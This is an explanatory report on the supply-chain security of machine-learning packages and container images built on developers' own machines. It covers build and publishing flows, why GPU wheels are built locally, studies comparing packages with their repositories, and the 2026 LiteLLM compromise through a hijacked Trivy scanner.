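# Security of machine-learning packages and containers published from developer laptops and unmanaged machines

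## What is pushed from a laptop, and why is it built there?

Machine-learning software mostly reaches its users as prebuilt files. People who want PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, seldom compile it from source code; they run one command to download a copy that somebody else compiled. The two main kinds of prebuilt file are Python packages and container images, both called artefacts in this report. A Python package is a bundle of code that other Python programs can load. A container image packs a program with the libraries and system files it needs, so that it runs on machines without them installed. Users download artefacts from a registry, a server that stores them under agreed names, such as the Python Package Index (PyPI) for packages or Docker Hub for images.

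Packages and containers are built from source code, and the publisher chooses the machine that runs the build. Some projects use a shared service that starts a fresh computer for every job and keeps a log. Others use a maintainer's laptop, which is also used for everyday tasks such as email. Both kinds of build can be published to the same registry under the same project name, and users who install the result run whatever code went into it. If the build happened on one person's computer, nobody else can readily tell what that code was.

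### A Python package: build, upload, install

The Python Packaging User Guide's *The Packaging Flow* lists, in order, the few steps for publishing a package. They start from a source tree, the folder that holds the project's code, which is usually copied from a version control system such as Git. Git stores a project's history as a chain of saved changes called commits. Publishers typically build a release from a commit with a tag, a readable label that gives the version number. A configuration file in the same folder gives the package's name and version and specifies the build tool.

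The guide's tutorial for beginners, *Packaging Python Projects*, shows the whole process with a toy package whose single function adds one to a number. The publisher types `python3 -m build` on their own computer. The build program installs the packages that the configuration file lists as build requirements, then writes two files to that computer without uploading anything to PyPI. One is a source distribution, or sdist, an archive of source code that the user's machine builds during installation. The other is a wheel, a ready-to-install package that needs only unpacking. The toy wheel works on any computer because it contains only Python code. If a package contains compiled code, which has already been translated into instructions for a particular processor, the publisher needs a separate wheel for each combination of Python version, operating system and processor type.

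To upload, the publisher opens an account and creates an API token, a secret string that lets anyone who has it act on the account. In the tutorial, beginners create a token that covers the entire account. A small program called twine then sends both files, using the token as the password. The tutorial uses TestPyPI, a separate server for experiments, but a real upload works in much the same way.

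PyPI's *Upload API* specifies that publishers send each file in a separate request, along with its type (wheel or sdist), the package's name and version, the compatible Python version, and a digest, which is a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. Publishers can also add descriptive fields such as an author, a summary or a link to a code repository. The first file uploaded under a new version number creates the release.

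None of these fields establishes which commit the publisher built from, on what machine, with which compiler, or with which extra packages installed during the build. An edit that the maintainer never committed to Git can end up in the wheel without appearing in the public repository. The wheel and the sdist may come from different computers, since only a shared name and version number link them. The digest doesn't show how the file was built, because the uploading machine computes it from the finished file. In *distutils.command.upload md5_digest*, a discussion on Python's bug tracker, one developer explained that PyPI could not rely on the digest for security because anyone able to alter the file in transit could alter the digest too. An optional field can provide more information through attestations, which are signed statements about the file. PyPI rejects an upload if it cannot verify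 the attestations that come with it, but a publisher can leave the field empty.

A user downloads and installs a package by running `pip install` with its name. The installer, pip, uses a wheel if one fits and otherwise builds the package from the sdist on the user's computer, again out of PyPI's view. A suspicious user can read the source code in an sdist before installing it, but a wheel full of compiled code is much harder to examine. In an April 2026 article about Fromager, a tool for rebuilding packages from source, Red Hat calls such wheels opaque because users cannot see which compiler settings were used or whether somebody tampered with the source before the build. Red Hat uses Fromager for the AI products it sells and so has an interest in the point, but it is hard to dispute. Specialists can partly reconstruct a program from its processor instructions, but the work is slow and few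 people would do it before installing a package.

### A container image: build, push, pull

Container images are built and published in a similar way, though the terms differ. Docker, the company whose tools made containers common, describes the process in its guide *Build, tag, and publish an image*. The publisher writes a Dockerfile, which is a list of instructions, and runs `docker build` on the folder that contains it. In one of the guide's examples, the builder starts from a base image, an existing image that includes Python 3.12, and downloads it from Docker Hub if the machine has no copy. It then creates a user account inside the image, copies in a list of required packages, runs pip to install them, and copies in the application. The resulting image is a stack of layers, each holding the file changes that one instruction made.

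The two routes meet at the pip step, because a bad package on PyPI can become part of an image whose publisher did nothing wrong. Machine-learning images contain many packages, any of which could be a bad one. In *The maturity gap in ML pipeline infrastructure* (2026), Chainguard, a company that sells pared-down images, reports counting 269 packages and 1,035 executable programs in one nightly PyTorch image on 7 January 2026.

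The builder gives the finished image a long identifier that is hard to remember, so the publisher adds a name such as `my-username/my-image:v1`. The part after the colon is the tag, a readable label like a tag in Git. Docker uses `latest` if the publisher leaves it out. `docker login` handles the credentials, and `docker push` sends the image to the registry. *Ship and operate*, Copes's tutorial on running containers, notes that the push uploads only the layers the registry lacks and ends by printing the image's digest. The push also sends a manifest, which the Open Container Initiative (OCI), the body that maintains the standards for registries, defines as an indexed list of layers plus a pointer to the image's configuration.

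An image registry therefore receives more information about a build than PyPI does. The command `docker image history` prints the instruction behind each layer and the layer's age. In Docker's example, the publisher's own layers are eight seconds old and the oldest layer of the base image is two months old. According to Docker's *Build attestations*, the builder also adds a minimal provenance record to every image by default. A provenance record describes what an artefact was built from, how, and by which system. Docker's *Provenance attestations* lists timestamps, build parameters, version control details and the files used in the build among its possible contents. The record helps an honest publisher trace an old build, but it is weak evidence for anybody else, because the builder runs on the publisher's machine and whoever controls that machine controls what the record contains. The layer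 history is also incomplete. An entry for copying the application folder shows that a folder was copied, but not whether its files matched any public commit.

A user then pulls the image by name. The registry looks up the tag, finds the digest it currently points to, and serves the manifest and layers. ORAS's *Understanding References in the Open Container Initiative (OCI) Standard* warns that tags are mutable, so the same tag can point to different digests over time. If a publisher pushes a new image as `latest`, the next person to pull `latest` gets the new one. Pulling by digest instead always returns the same bytes, which protects the user against a later swap but doesn't show how those bytes got into the registry.

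### Four kinds of build machine

Both walkthroughs work on any computer with the right tools installed, and for security it matters a good deal which computer it is.

A workstation is the computer a person uses for daily work, and many workstations are laptops. A managed laptop is one that an employer configures, installs security updates on and monitors. Its user still browses the web on it and tries out other people's code.

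An unmanaged machine has no organisation doing those jobs. Examples include a personal computer, a server that a university lab bought and one student looks after, and a GPU machine whose password a whole research group shares. Academic clusters are harder to classify. Mila, a Quebec research institute, tells users compiling one demanding package on its cluster to submit the build as a dedicated job and keep it off the login nodes, the machines through which everyone connects. Somebody clearly administers that cluster, but a software project whose maintainer builds there has no say in how it is run.

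Projects can instead use a hosted build service such as GitHub Actions, run by the code-hosting company GitHub. The project keeps a workflow, a file of build commands, in its repository, and a machine called a runner carries out the commands. With the hosted version, GitHub supplies and maintains the runner and starts a new virtual machine for each job, except at the smallest size, which shares a machine. Developers do not log in to these machines, and nothing one job leaves on the disk remains for the next.

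Projects can also connect their own machine, called a self-hosted runner, to the same service. According to GitHub's *Self-hosted runners*, the owner is responsible for maintaining the machine, which can be physical or virtual, on the premises or in a cloud, and does not need a clean system for every job. A desktop PC under somebody's desk therefore qualifies. A release from such a runner comes from an automated workflow with a log, but it may have been compiled alongside whatever the previous job left behind.

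The categories can also combine, as when an automated job depends on an image that one person built by hand. TileOPs, a project that develops code for graphics processors, runs automated jobs on self-hosted runners that start from a container image. According to the notes on one change to that image, a maintainer has to rebuild and push it manually from a machine with a graphics processor, then restart the runners with the new tag. The same notes say that the build can silently fetch certain components over the network if they are missing from the source folder, so material can enter an artefact without appearing in any upload form.

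### Why machine-learning projects build on their own machines

The maintainer of a package written purely in Python has little reason to avoid a hosted build service, since the build is short and the free machines are sufficient. But machine-learning packages often contain code for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running neural networks. For NVIDIA's GPUs, developers write this code with CUDA, the company's programming platform. The compiled code works only with certain versions of CUDA, and often only with certain versions of PyTorch, so the number of wheels multiplies as a package supports more versions of each.

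One example is FlashAttention, a library by Tri Dao and colleagues that speeds up attention, a central operation in most language models. A wheel's filename has fields for the Python version, operating system and processor, but not for the CUDA or PyTorch version. *flash-attention pre-build wheels* (Morioka, 2025), an independent collection of FlashAttention builds, records both in a label on the version number, as in `2.8.3+cu130torch2.9`. Astral, the company behind the installer uv, runs a separate index of GPU packages for each CUDA version. In *Installing flash-attn without compiling it*, Willison describes giving up on a source build after an hour and a half on a rented GPU machine, then finding 83 files to choose from on the official release page.

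An invented project shows how the number grows. Suppose it supports five Python versions, three CUDA versions, two PyTorch versions and two processor types:

5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 wheels

60 wheels × 40 minutes = 2,400 minutes = 40 machine-hours

One computer would take most of two days to run the 60 builds one after another. That time alone doesn't rule out a free hosted service, which can run builds in parallel. GitHub allows a free account 20 standard jobs at once, so the builds would run in three rounds and finish in about two hours, at no charge.

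The 40 minutes, however, depend on the machine. The figures below come from GitHub's *Supported runners and hardware resources*, *Machine sizes for larger runners* and *Actions runner pricing*, and from the service's published limits.

| Linux runner | Processor cores | Memory | Disk | Price for a public project | Longest job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hosted | 4 | 16 GB | 14 GB | free | 6 hours |
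| Larger hosted, 64-core x64 | 64 | 256 GB | 2,040 GB | $0.162 a minute | 6 hours |
| Larger hosted, with GPU | 4, plus one Tesla T4 | 28 GB | 176 GB | $0.052 a minute | 6 hours |
| Self-hosted | owner's choice | owner's choice | owner's choice | no fee; owner pays for the machine | 5 days |

If the 40 minutes was measured on a 64-core machine, the job would take at least 10 hours and 40 minutes on a standard GitHub runner, which has four cores, and GitHub would stop it after six hours. If it was measured on four cores, the job would finish well within that limit.

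Real projects fall on both sides of that line. The installation notes for *flash-attn 2.8.3.post1* give a compile time of three to five minutes on a 64-core machine, or about two hours without ninja, a program that spreads the work over several cores. Simple scaling from those figures suggests that one wheel would take roughly 30 to 80 minutes on four cores, well inside the limit. But Morioka reports that hosted runners cannot finish some combinations of versions in the time allowed, and uses a self-hosted runner for them.

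Memory probably explains part of the difference. Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, a library for running trained models, includes similar attention code. ONNX Runtime's *Set proper nvcc threads to avoid OOM* describes its developers' build on a machine with four processors and 28 GB of memory. The build launched 16 compiler threads, which used about 4 GB each on average and around 6 GB at peak, and the machine ran out of memory. A free GitHub runner has 16 GB, enough for only four such threads at average use or two at peak. Running fewer threads at once avoids the problem but slows an already long build.

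Maintainers can also reduce the number of wheels they build. PyTorch's *Flash Attention 3 Wheels* announced official builds of the third version of FlashAttention, which previously had no standard set of ready-made wheels and took over an hour to compile without parallel work. The new wheels use a stable binary interface, a fixed way for compiled code to call PyTorch, so one file works with every Python version from 3.10 and every PyTorch version from 2.9. If the invented project could do the same, it would no longer need separate wheels for each Python and PyTorch version, leaving 3 × 2 = 6 wheels, or four machine-hours. A small team may not have time for the engineering work, and the change wouldn't help users on older versions.

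Developers need a GPU to test GPU code but not to compile it, so the scarcity of GPUs on hosted build services only partly explains why packages are built on laptops. GitHub's standard runners have no GPU, and the only model it rents out is a Tesla T4 with 16 GB of memory. Hugging Face's *Building and testing kernels with GitHub Actions* describes a setup that compiles GPU routines on ordinary processors, but checking that the code runs properly requires the right card. For example, the publisher of one community wheel, *FlashAttention 2.8.3*, rebuilt the library for Windows because upgrading PyTorch can break an existing installation, compiled it for one generation of NVIDIA cards, tested it by running real GPU code, and posted it with a digest and a warning to use it at one's own risk. A person with a suitable card can do all of this on one machine. With a hosted service, the same person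 would have to either compile in the cloud, download the file and test it at home, or rent a machine with the right card.

File sizes add another difficulty, though they affect where an artefact is published more than where it is built. By default, PyPI allows at most 100 MB per file and 10 GB per project, according to its *Storage Limits*. GPU wheels run into both limits. CUDA Quantum, NVIDIA's toolkit for quantum computing, had a 105.8 MB wheel refused in a trial upload, according to its request for more space. The GPU edition of ONNX Runtime asked for 100 GiB in total, because each release takes up about 3 GiB and the default limit leaves room for only three. PyPI's guidelines say that allowances above 200 MiB are generally granted for large compiled binaries that support different GPUs, so the limit causes delay and some paperwork more than it prevents publication. Even so, pypackaging-native,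 a guide to the problems of packages with compiled code, describes keeping wheels under the limits as a lot of work and sometimes impossible.

Some projects host most or all of their wheels outside PyPI. *What to do about GPUs?*, an older thread on Python's discussion forum, reports that PyTorch kept most of its wheels on its own server and that RAPIDS, a large GPU project from NVIDIA, had given up on PyPI altogether. When Willison looked, FlashAttention's prebuilt wheels were available only from its GitHub release page. Users of these packages get used to installing from other addresses, where an official wheel and a stranger's wheel look much the same.

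Money would solve most of the technical problems. If the invented project rented 64-core machines from GitHub for all 2,400 minutes, half with x64 processors and half with cheaper ARM ones, the release would cost 1,200 × $0.162 + 1,200 × $0.098 = $312. If each wheel took five minutes, as FlashAttention's notes suggest is possible, the cost would fall to $39. Either sum would be minor for a company but might matter to a volunteer who releases every month. GitHub also offers the larger machines only to organisations on its Team and Enterprise Cloud plans. The community package collection conda-forge has shared GPU runners and machines for long builds, but a project must first submit a public request for access, as conda-forge's *How to configure self-hosted runners* explains.

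Morioka's collection is a fair example of what people do without a budget. It covers combinations of CUDA and PyTorch that the official project does not distribute. Its builds run on a mixture of free GitHub machines, a self-hosted runner, Amazon's build service and computing power donated by another user, and Morioka asks for sponsorship on the page. The operation is careful and its workflow is public, but it still depends on hardware that outsiders cannot inspect.

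Builds on actual laptops are less well documented than builds on self-hosted runners and borrowed GPU machines, partly because a laptop build leaves no public log. Some laptop builds must be due to habit. Chainguard traces the field's relaxed practices to its academic roots, where people mostly trusted one another. A research group usually writes its GPU code on a machine that already has the right card, the right CUDA version and a working copy of PyTorch. Once the code runs there, publishing it takes two more commands, while setting up a hosted build that produces the same wheel can take days.

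## Why is a release built on a workstation hard to trust?

A workstation with the right GPU and compilers for a release usually also has a browser, a mail program, packages written by hundreds of strangers and the credentials for publishing. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an attacker can corrupt a release. In a build compromise, the attacker changes the tools, dependencies or scripts so that the build adds malicious code. In a publishing compromise, the attacker steals a credential and uploads a malicious artefact directly. On a workstation, one break-in often makes both possible. A maintainer in a hurry can also cause some failures without any attacker.

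### What goes wrong on the machine

Developers regularly run other people's code, and installing a Python package can execute code from it immediately. That code runs with the developer's own permissions, so it can read any file the developer can read and alter many of the tools that will build the next release. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) describes a September 2026 case in which packages from MemTensor, which makes memory software for AI agents, carried a program that collected credentials for clouds, registries and source code. *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) summarises a campaign against JavaScript packages in which the malware took credentials even from people who cancelled the installation partway through.

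A developer's workstation often also holds the credentials for publishing. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) on two attacks that spring, this kind of malware collects API tokens from developers' machines, and the attackers use them to put the same malware into more packages. PyPI's API tokens are long-lived, so if the developer doesn't notice the break-in, a thief can wait months before using one.

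Files that the maintainer never meant to publish can also end up in the artefact. *Incident Report* (Durbin, 2024) describes one case. Ee Durbin, director of infrastructure at the Python Software Foundation, kept hitting GitHub's limits on anonymous requests while working on the software that deploys PyPI. To get around them, Durbin pasted a personal access token into a local source file but never committed the edit. The release script was meant to keep such edits out, and set them aside with `git stash` before building the container image and pushing it to Docker Hub. But Python had already saved a compiled copy (bytecode) of the edited file, including the token, in a cache folder. The script left that copy in place, and the build put it into the image.

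The token gave administrator access to the GitHub organisations behind Python and PyPI. The first image containing it was published in March 2023, and nobody reported the leak until June 2024, when researchers at the security company JFrog found it. Durbin revoked the token within 17 minutes of the report and found no sign that anyone had misused it. As JFrog (2024) pointed out, the image also contained the matching source file, which did not contain the token, so anyone who read only the image's source code would have missed the leak.

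Leftover bytecode is uncommon on PyPI. *Beyond Source* (Chen, Xie and Li, 2026) examined 1,034,843 PyPI artefacts and found bytecode in 7,388 of them, or 0.7%. These held 28,193 bytecode files with no source file beside them. Among those from recent Python versions, about two thirds were leftover caches, and the rest looked more like deliberate attempts to ship code without its source. Large companies make packaging mistakes too. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that a file in a release of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, pointed to an archive of the tool's full source code. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging. A hosted build would not necessarily have prevented this, since an automated workflow can also package the wrong file.

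When something goes wrong on a workstation, there may be no independent record of it. Durbin could not determine when the token was created, because GitHub's account security logs go back only 90 days, or when the images were uploaded, because Docker Hub keeps no history of images their owner has removed. JFrog had to supply the dates. An investigator would get little more from PyPI, because it does not require publishers to record how they built a file.

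A release also doesn't need anyone else's approval. The beginner's upload in the last section took one person, one token and a few commands. Often only one person has looked at the source code, too. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, looked for signs of review in 5,861 updates to popular PyPI packages. They found that 24.3% of the updates had been fully reviewed and 30.0% had not been reviewed at all. The data are from 2021 and now old, but the explanation still sounds right: small groups of maintainers check outsiders' changes and accept their own without review. A single account can also be enough for an attacker. Kovacs (2026), in *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI*, reports that a hacker used one developer's GitHub account to replace the release files of a command-line tool from the cloud company OVHcloud with versions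 that stole secrets.

Researchers traced the compromise of that account back to March, about seven months before the October report. Such long delays are more likely on an unmanaged machine, where nobody checks for missing security updates or strange network connections. A managed laptop reduces this risk, but its monitoring software may not reliably distinguish a malicious build tool from an ordinary one, because developers' computers compile and run unfamiliar programs all the time.

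### A clean repository and an altered wheel

Suppose two people maintain a small GPU library. They review every change, and the commit they tag as version 1.4 contains nothing malicious. One of them builds the release on a laptop. A month earlier, a package installed for an unrelated experiment replaced the laptop's C++ compiler with an altered copy. The copy works normally, except that when it compiles this library, it adds a short routine that runs whenever someone loads the module.

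The maintainer copies the tagged commit into an empty folder to exclude leftover files, then starts the build, which downloads fresh copies of the Python packages it needs. Neither precaution helps, because the build still uses the machine's compromised compiler. It produces a clean sdist and a wheel containing the altered module. Most users install the wheel, though the few who build from the sdist with their own compilers get a clean library.

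In his Turing Award lecture, published in 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that secretly inserted a back door into the programs it compiled. An altered dependency would work as well. Many Python projects use Cython, which translates Python-like code into C, and a tampered copy could add a back door during translation.

Code review couldn't catch the malicious routine because nobody had put it in a commit. A cautious user who reads the sdist finds the same clean code the reviewers saw.

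A malware scan has a better chance, because it examines the wheel itself. It may detect the routine if the attacker has reused code from earlier malware, or if loading the module on a test machine reveals an unexpected network connection. A new routine that stays inactive for a few weeks could pass both checks. Scanners that look for suspicious patterns in Python code would find nothing, since the routine exists only as processor instructions. Even in Python code, these scanners have trouble distinguishing malicious uses of a function from legitimate ones. *LastPyMile* (Vu, Massacci and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a text-decoding function that malware uses to hide network addresses and the popular package urllib3 uses to read certificates. Flagging every use would give reviewers too many false alarms. At the time of that study, PyPI avoided the problem by scanning only each package's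 installation script. PyPI now relies on outside researchers to scan uploads and report malware, and it receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, in addition to new versions of existing ones.

The digest matches perfectly, because the laptop computed it from a wheel that was already altered. It would reveal only a later swap.

The developer's own signature has the same weakness, because the maintainer signs the altered wheel in good faith and the signature is genuine. If an attacker had stolen only the API token and uploaded a different wheel, anyone who checked for a signature would have noticed it was missing. Keeping the signing key on a separate hardware device prevents a thief from copying it, but the owner can still use it to sign a bad file.

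Comparing the wheel with one built on another computer could expose the routine, but a harmless difference between the two machines can look much the same at first. Solarin and colleagues rebuilt version 0.2.1 of a package called tidesurf and got different C files from the published ones. The files differed because the project had not fixed its Cython version, and the original build used 3.2.3 while the rebuild used 3.2.6. Somebody has to find the cause of each mismatch before calling it an attack.

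### Why GPU wheels and large images are harder to inspect

Python bytecode is still fairly easy to turn back into readable code with a decompiler. Chen and colleagues tried decompilers on 204,904 bytecode files from recent Python versions, and at least one produced source code for all but three. They did not check that the recovered code behaved identically, and deliberately malformed files could crash the decompilers. Compiled C++ is much harder to decompile, because the compiler discards most names and rearranges the program to make it faster.

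GPU packages also contain machine code for the graphics card, often with a separate version for each generation of cards. A test machine without a graphics card cannot run this code. The GPU code also makes the file larger and gives an inspector more to check, and a subtle change to it could alter a model's results without causing an error. An attacker who wanted to steal files would more likely alter the CPU code, since GPU code cannot open files or network connections by itself.

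Wheels can also contain libraries by other people. auditwheel finds the compiled libraries that a package needs and copies them from the build machine into the wheel, so whatever is installed on a laptop can become part of the release. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found bundled libraries in only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular packages, but through dependencies these packages affect 28% of PyPI. Existing vulnerability scanners either ignore the copies or misjudge where they came from. The copies' versions can also be hard to identify. Among the 50 libraries that packages bundle most often, a simple text search finds the version of only 24%, and 10% contain no version information.

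The team's own method does better, identifying the origin in 73.4% of cases. It fingerprints the parts of each library that auditwheel leaves untouched and looks for the same fingerprint in old Linux packages. If it finds none, it tries to get the version number from the library itself. The method works well for standard libraries that have a public original to match, but an altered build of a project's own GPU code has none.

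Container images multiply the problem, because each one holds so many packages. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured the source code behind a typical AI system. They started from 48 open-source projects and followed their dependencies to 11,508 packages with about 392 million lines of code. If a reviewer read 1,000 lines an hour, which is generous, and worked 1,700 hours a year, the reading would take:

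392,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 392,000 hours

392,000 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 230 years

No single image contains all of that, and nobody would inspect one by reading every line. Reading also covers only the source code, so after 230 years the reviewer would still not know whether the compiled files in the image were built from it.

### How far published packages differ from their repositories

Researchers can measure part of the gap by comparing the files in a package with those in the project's public repository. They use "phantom" for a file or line that appears only in the package. Vu and colleagues compared each artefact with every commit on every branch of the project, while Imtiaz and Williams compared each update with the commit tagged for that version. Both studies' figures describe PyPI as it was in 2021 or earlier.

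A newer comparison, *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich, White et al., 2026), examined 10,449 releases of popular packages containing only Python code. It used two tools, Oracle's macaron and Google's oss-rebuild, to identify each release's source commit and rebuild the wheel. It then checked whether the Python files in the published wheel matched that commit, ignoring comments and formatting.

| Study | Sample | Compared with | Result |
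|---|---|---|---|
| Vu and colleagues, 2021 (history) | 93,252 artefacts of 2,438 packages | any commit in the repository | 65% of artefacts differ; 5.8% differ in Python files |
| Imtiaz and Williams, 2022 (history) | 6,089 updates to 788 packages | the commit tagged for the version | 34.3% of updates have phantom files; 7.7% have phantom lines |
| Dietrich and White, 2026, using macaron | 7,106 rebuilt releases | the commit macaron chose | Python files match in 83.9% |
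| Dietrich and White, 2026, using oss-rebuild | 5,908 rebuilt releases | the commit oss-rebuild chose | Python files match in 93.8% |

Most of the differences are harmless. Build tools write version numbers and dates into files and add descriptions of the package. In Imtiaz and Williams's sample, 46.1% of the phantom files were generated C or C++ header files, and another 7.4% were compiled binaries. The wheels of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, contain both. These differences make it harder to spot a harmful one. In the altered-compiler example, a comparison would flag the compiled module as a phantom, but it would also flag that module in a wheel built with an unaltered compiler, because projects don't normally keep compiled files in their repositories.

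The method is more useful for packages written only in Python, because differences in Python files are rare enough for a person to look at. Vu and colleagues proposed running malware scanners on only those differences. Their comparison accepts a file that matches any commit, so a release that brought back an old, vulnerable version of a file would pass.

The encouraging match rates from 2026 cover only releases that the tools managed to rebuild. Of all 10,449 releases, macaron confirmed the Python source of 57% and oss-rebuild confirmed that of 53%. For many of the rest, the tools could not find the repository or commit, or could not complete the build. Dietrich and White do not treat a mismatch as evidence of an attack. They also left out 1,731 releases with compiled parts, which neither tool rebuilds. GPU wheels belong to that group, so the best recent figures provide very little evidence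 about the packages that maintainers are most likely to build on their own machines.

These samples show how often a package differs from its repository, but they don't separate releases built on workstations from those built elsewhere.

### When a local build is safer

A careful maintainer can make a local build much safer than a carelessly configured hosted build by using a separate computer that never goes online instead of an everyday laptop. The maintainer would install compilers from a trusted source, bring in the tagged commit and saved copies of every dependency on a drive, and carry the finished wheel to another machine for upload. The build computer would hold no publishing credentials, and a newly released malicious package could not reach it unless the maintainer brought it in.

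Hosted builds also have weaknesses. PyPI's report warns maintainers about workflows that outsiders can trigger, text from strangers that the service may run as a command, and build tools that a workflow references by a movable tag. The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes attackers who abused a project's release workflows to distribute malicious versions of its software. An offline build computer would have had no such workflow to abuse.

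The offline routine is slow, though, and probably few volunteers would keep it up for dozens of wheels per release. In response to the leaked token, Durbin instead recommended building on automated systems from clean source code. That seems the better advice for most projects, provided somebody secures the workflow.

An outsider can't tell a careful maintainer's wheel from a careless one's, because both are uploaded with the same few fields filled in. Telling them apart would require the exact commit, the versions and digests of the compiler and every dependency, and the commands that produced the wheel. A maintainer can publish all of this, which would make the release much easier to check. But a list written on the laptop is only as reliable as the laptop, and the altered compiler in the example would report its usual version number. A record from a build system that the maintainer cannot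 edit would be stronger evidence, and SLSA, a specification for grading builds, ranks such records higher. A matching wheel built on somebody else's computer with a separately obtained compiler would be stronger still, since an attacker would have to make the same change on both machines.

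## How have malicious releases bypassed a project's own build process?

On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs call many companies' language models through one interface. LiteLLM's releases normally came from an automated pipeline on a hosted build service. In a publishing compromise of the kind described in the last section, the attacker bypassed that pipeline by obtaining the project's PyPI token and uploading wheels prepared elsewhere. Nobody had tampered with the main branch of LiteLLM's public repository. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions before it blocked the package.

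### How a security scanner exposed the token

The attack began in another project, Trivy, a security scanner that software projects use to check their code and images for known weaknesses. According to Akamai (2026), a group called TeamPCP stole a personal access token from Trivy by exploiting a badly configured GitHub workflow that starts when somebody proposes a change to the code, which anyone can do in a public project. Reports that the group had used the token appeared on 19 March, three weeks after the theft. Datadog traces the campaign from Trivy through several other targets, including npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, to PyPI.

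*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives the fullest account of how a compromised copy of the scanner Trivy got access to LiteLLM's publishing credentials. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its own pipeline without pinning it to an exact version, so a compromised copy could arrive without anyone at LiteLLM changing a line. Every step, from testing to publishing, shared one environment on the build service CircleCI. That environment held the credentials for PyPI and for publishing container images as environment variables, which any program running there can read. The compromised scanner could therefore read them, although it needed none of them to do its work.

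Correcting any one of these weaknesses would probably have stopped the attack or made it much harder. If LiteLLM had pinned Trivy to a specific commit, the scanner could not have changed unnoticed; pinning it to a movable tag would have been weaker. If the scanner had run in its own environment, it would not have had access to the PyPI token. A credential that expired within minutes would have been little use to an attacker trying to upload files later from another computer. LiteLLM has since adopted Trusted Publishing, which replaces the stored token with a short-lived credential issued to a named build workflow.

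LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), which the company revised over several days, includes its first explanation, that the attacker may have compromised a maintainer's PyPI account. That could easily have happened on a laptop. Dholakia and Jaff instead place the theft inside the pipeline, and PyPI also attributes the uploads to a token exposed through Trivy. None of these sources mentions a developer's device.

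Integrity360 (2026) reports that the attackers also used maintainers' GitHub accounts during the incident, which a PyPI token alone would not have allowed. The pipeline may also have held GitHub credentials, since Dholakia and Jaff include GitHub among the keys they deleted or replaced. They present their account as their current understanding, and Google's security team Mandiant was still investigating when they wrote.

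### A file that runs whenever Python starts

The attacker uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC. LiteLLM's initial evidence indicated that the upload bypassed the project's official release workflow. The upload used a valid token, so PyPI had no obvious reason to reject it.

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the module for LiteLLM's proxy server, a shared gateway through which an organisation's programs reach language models. People who used LiteLLM only as a library might never have loaded that module. According to Integrity360's timeline, the attacker uploaded version 1.82.8 at 10:52. It contained the same code and a file called `litellm_init.pth`, which provided a second way to start it.

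Files ending in `.pth` are a legitimate feature of Python. Each time Python starts, it reads every `.pth` file in `site-packages`, the folder where pip installs packages. Most lines in these files name further folders where Python should look for code, but Python runs any line that begins with the word `import` as a command. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) lists everyday events that would therefore trigger a malicious file, such as running pip, starting a test suite or opening an editor that uses Python in the background.

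The malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.8 could run even if the user never imported the package. Some users would not have known they had it, because other packages, such as frameworks for building AI agents, can install LiteLLM as a dependency.

The start-up file also makes an infected machine hard to check safely. LiteLLM told users to find their version with `pip show litellm`, but pip is a Python program, so running that command in an environment with version 1.82.8 would start the malware again. KBY Technologies relays a JFrog warning that, in a later attack, running `pip uninstall` would also trigger the malicious file again. LiteLLM also suggested searching the folder for the file by name, which is safer because an ordinary file search does not start Python.

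Once running, the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys developers use to log in to other machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

### Discovery, and a disagreement about the time online

A bug in the malware led to its discovery. The start-up file launched a second Python process, which also read the file and launched another, and the processes multiplied until the machine failed. Integrity360 reports that this crashed a system at the company FutureSearch, whose researchers discovered the compromise at 11:48.

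*26th March 2026* (Willison, 2026) links to records of the response kept by Callum McMahon, who reported the malware to PyPI. McMahon investigated with Anthropic's Claude, which confirmed the malicious code in a fresh download inside an isolated container, then suggested PyPI's security contact address. The `.pth` file was 34,628 bytes long. An ordinary one often contains only a line or two, so a person looking through the wheel's contents would have had good reason to be suspicious.

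The attackers also tried to disrupt the response. Integrity360 reports that at 12:44 they flooded the public GitHub discussion with automated messages and used compromised maintainer accounts to close it as "not planned".

LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes; a quarantine prevents people from installing a package while PyPI investigates. PyPI gives a total of 2 hours and 32 minutes, with the first report arriving after 1 hour and 19 minutes. Counting from the first upload at 10:39, these figures give the following times:

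10:39 + 40 minutes = 11:19, quarantine according to LiteLLM

10:39 + 1 hour 19 minutes = 11:58, first report according to PyPI

10:39 + 2 hours 32 minutes = 13:11, quarantine according to PyPI

PyPI's figure fits the other evidence much better. FutureSearch had not yet found the malware at 11:19. It found it at 11:48, ten minutes before the first report in PyPI's timeline. The number of downloads also supports PyPI's figure. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute across all versions.

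119,000 ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 780 downloads a minute

119,000 ÷ 40 minutes ≈ 2,980 downloads a minute

The lower rate is about 46% of normal traffic, and PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations were fetching the newest version automatically. The higher rate would exceed LiteLLM's total normal traffic. Download counts only roughly indicate how many people installed a package, because automated systems also copy and scan new files, but a factor of nearly two is hard to explain by automated downloads.

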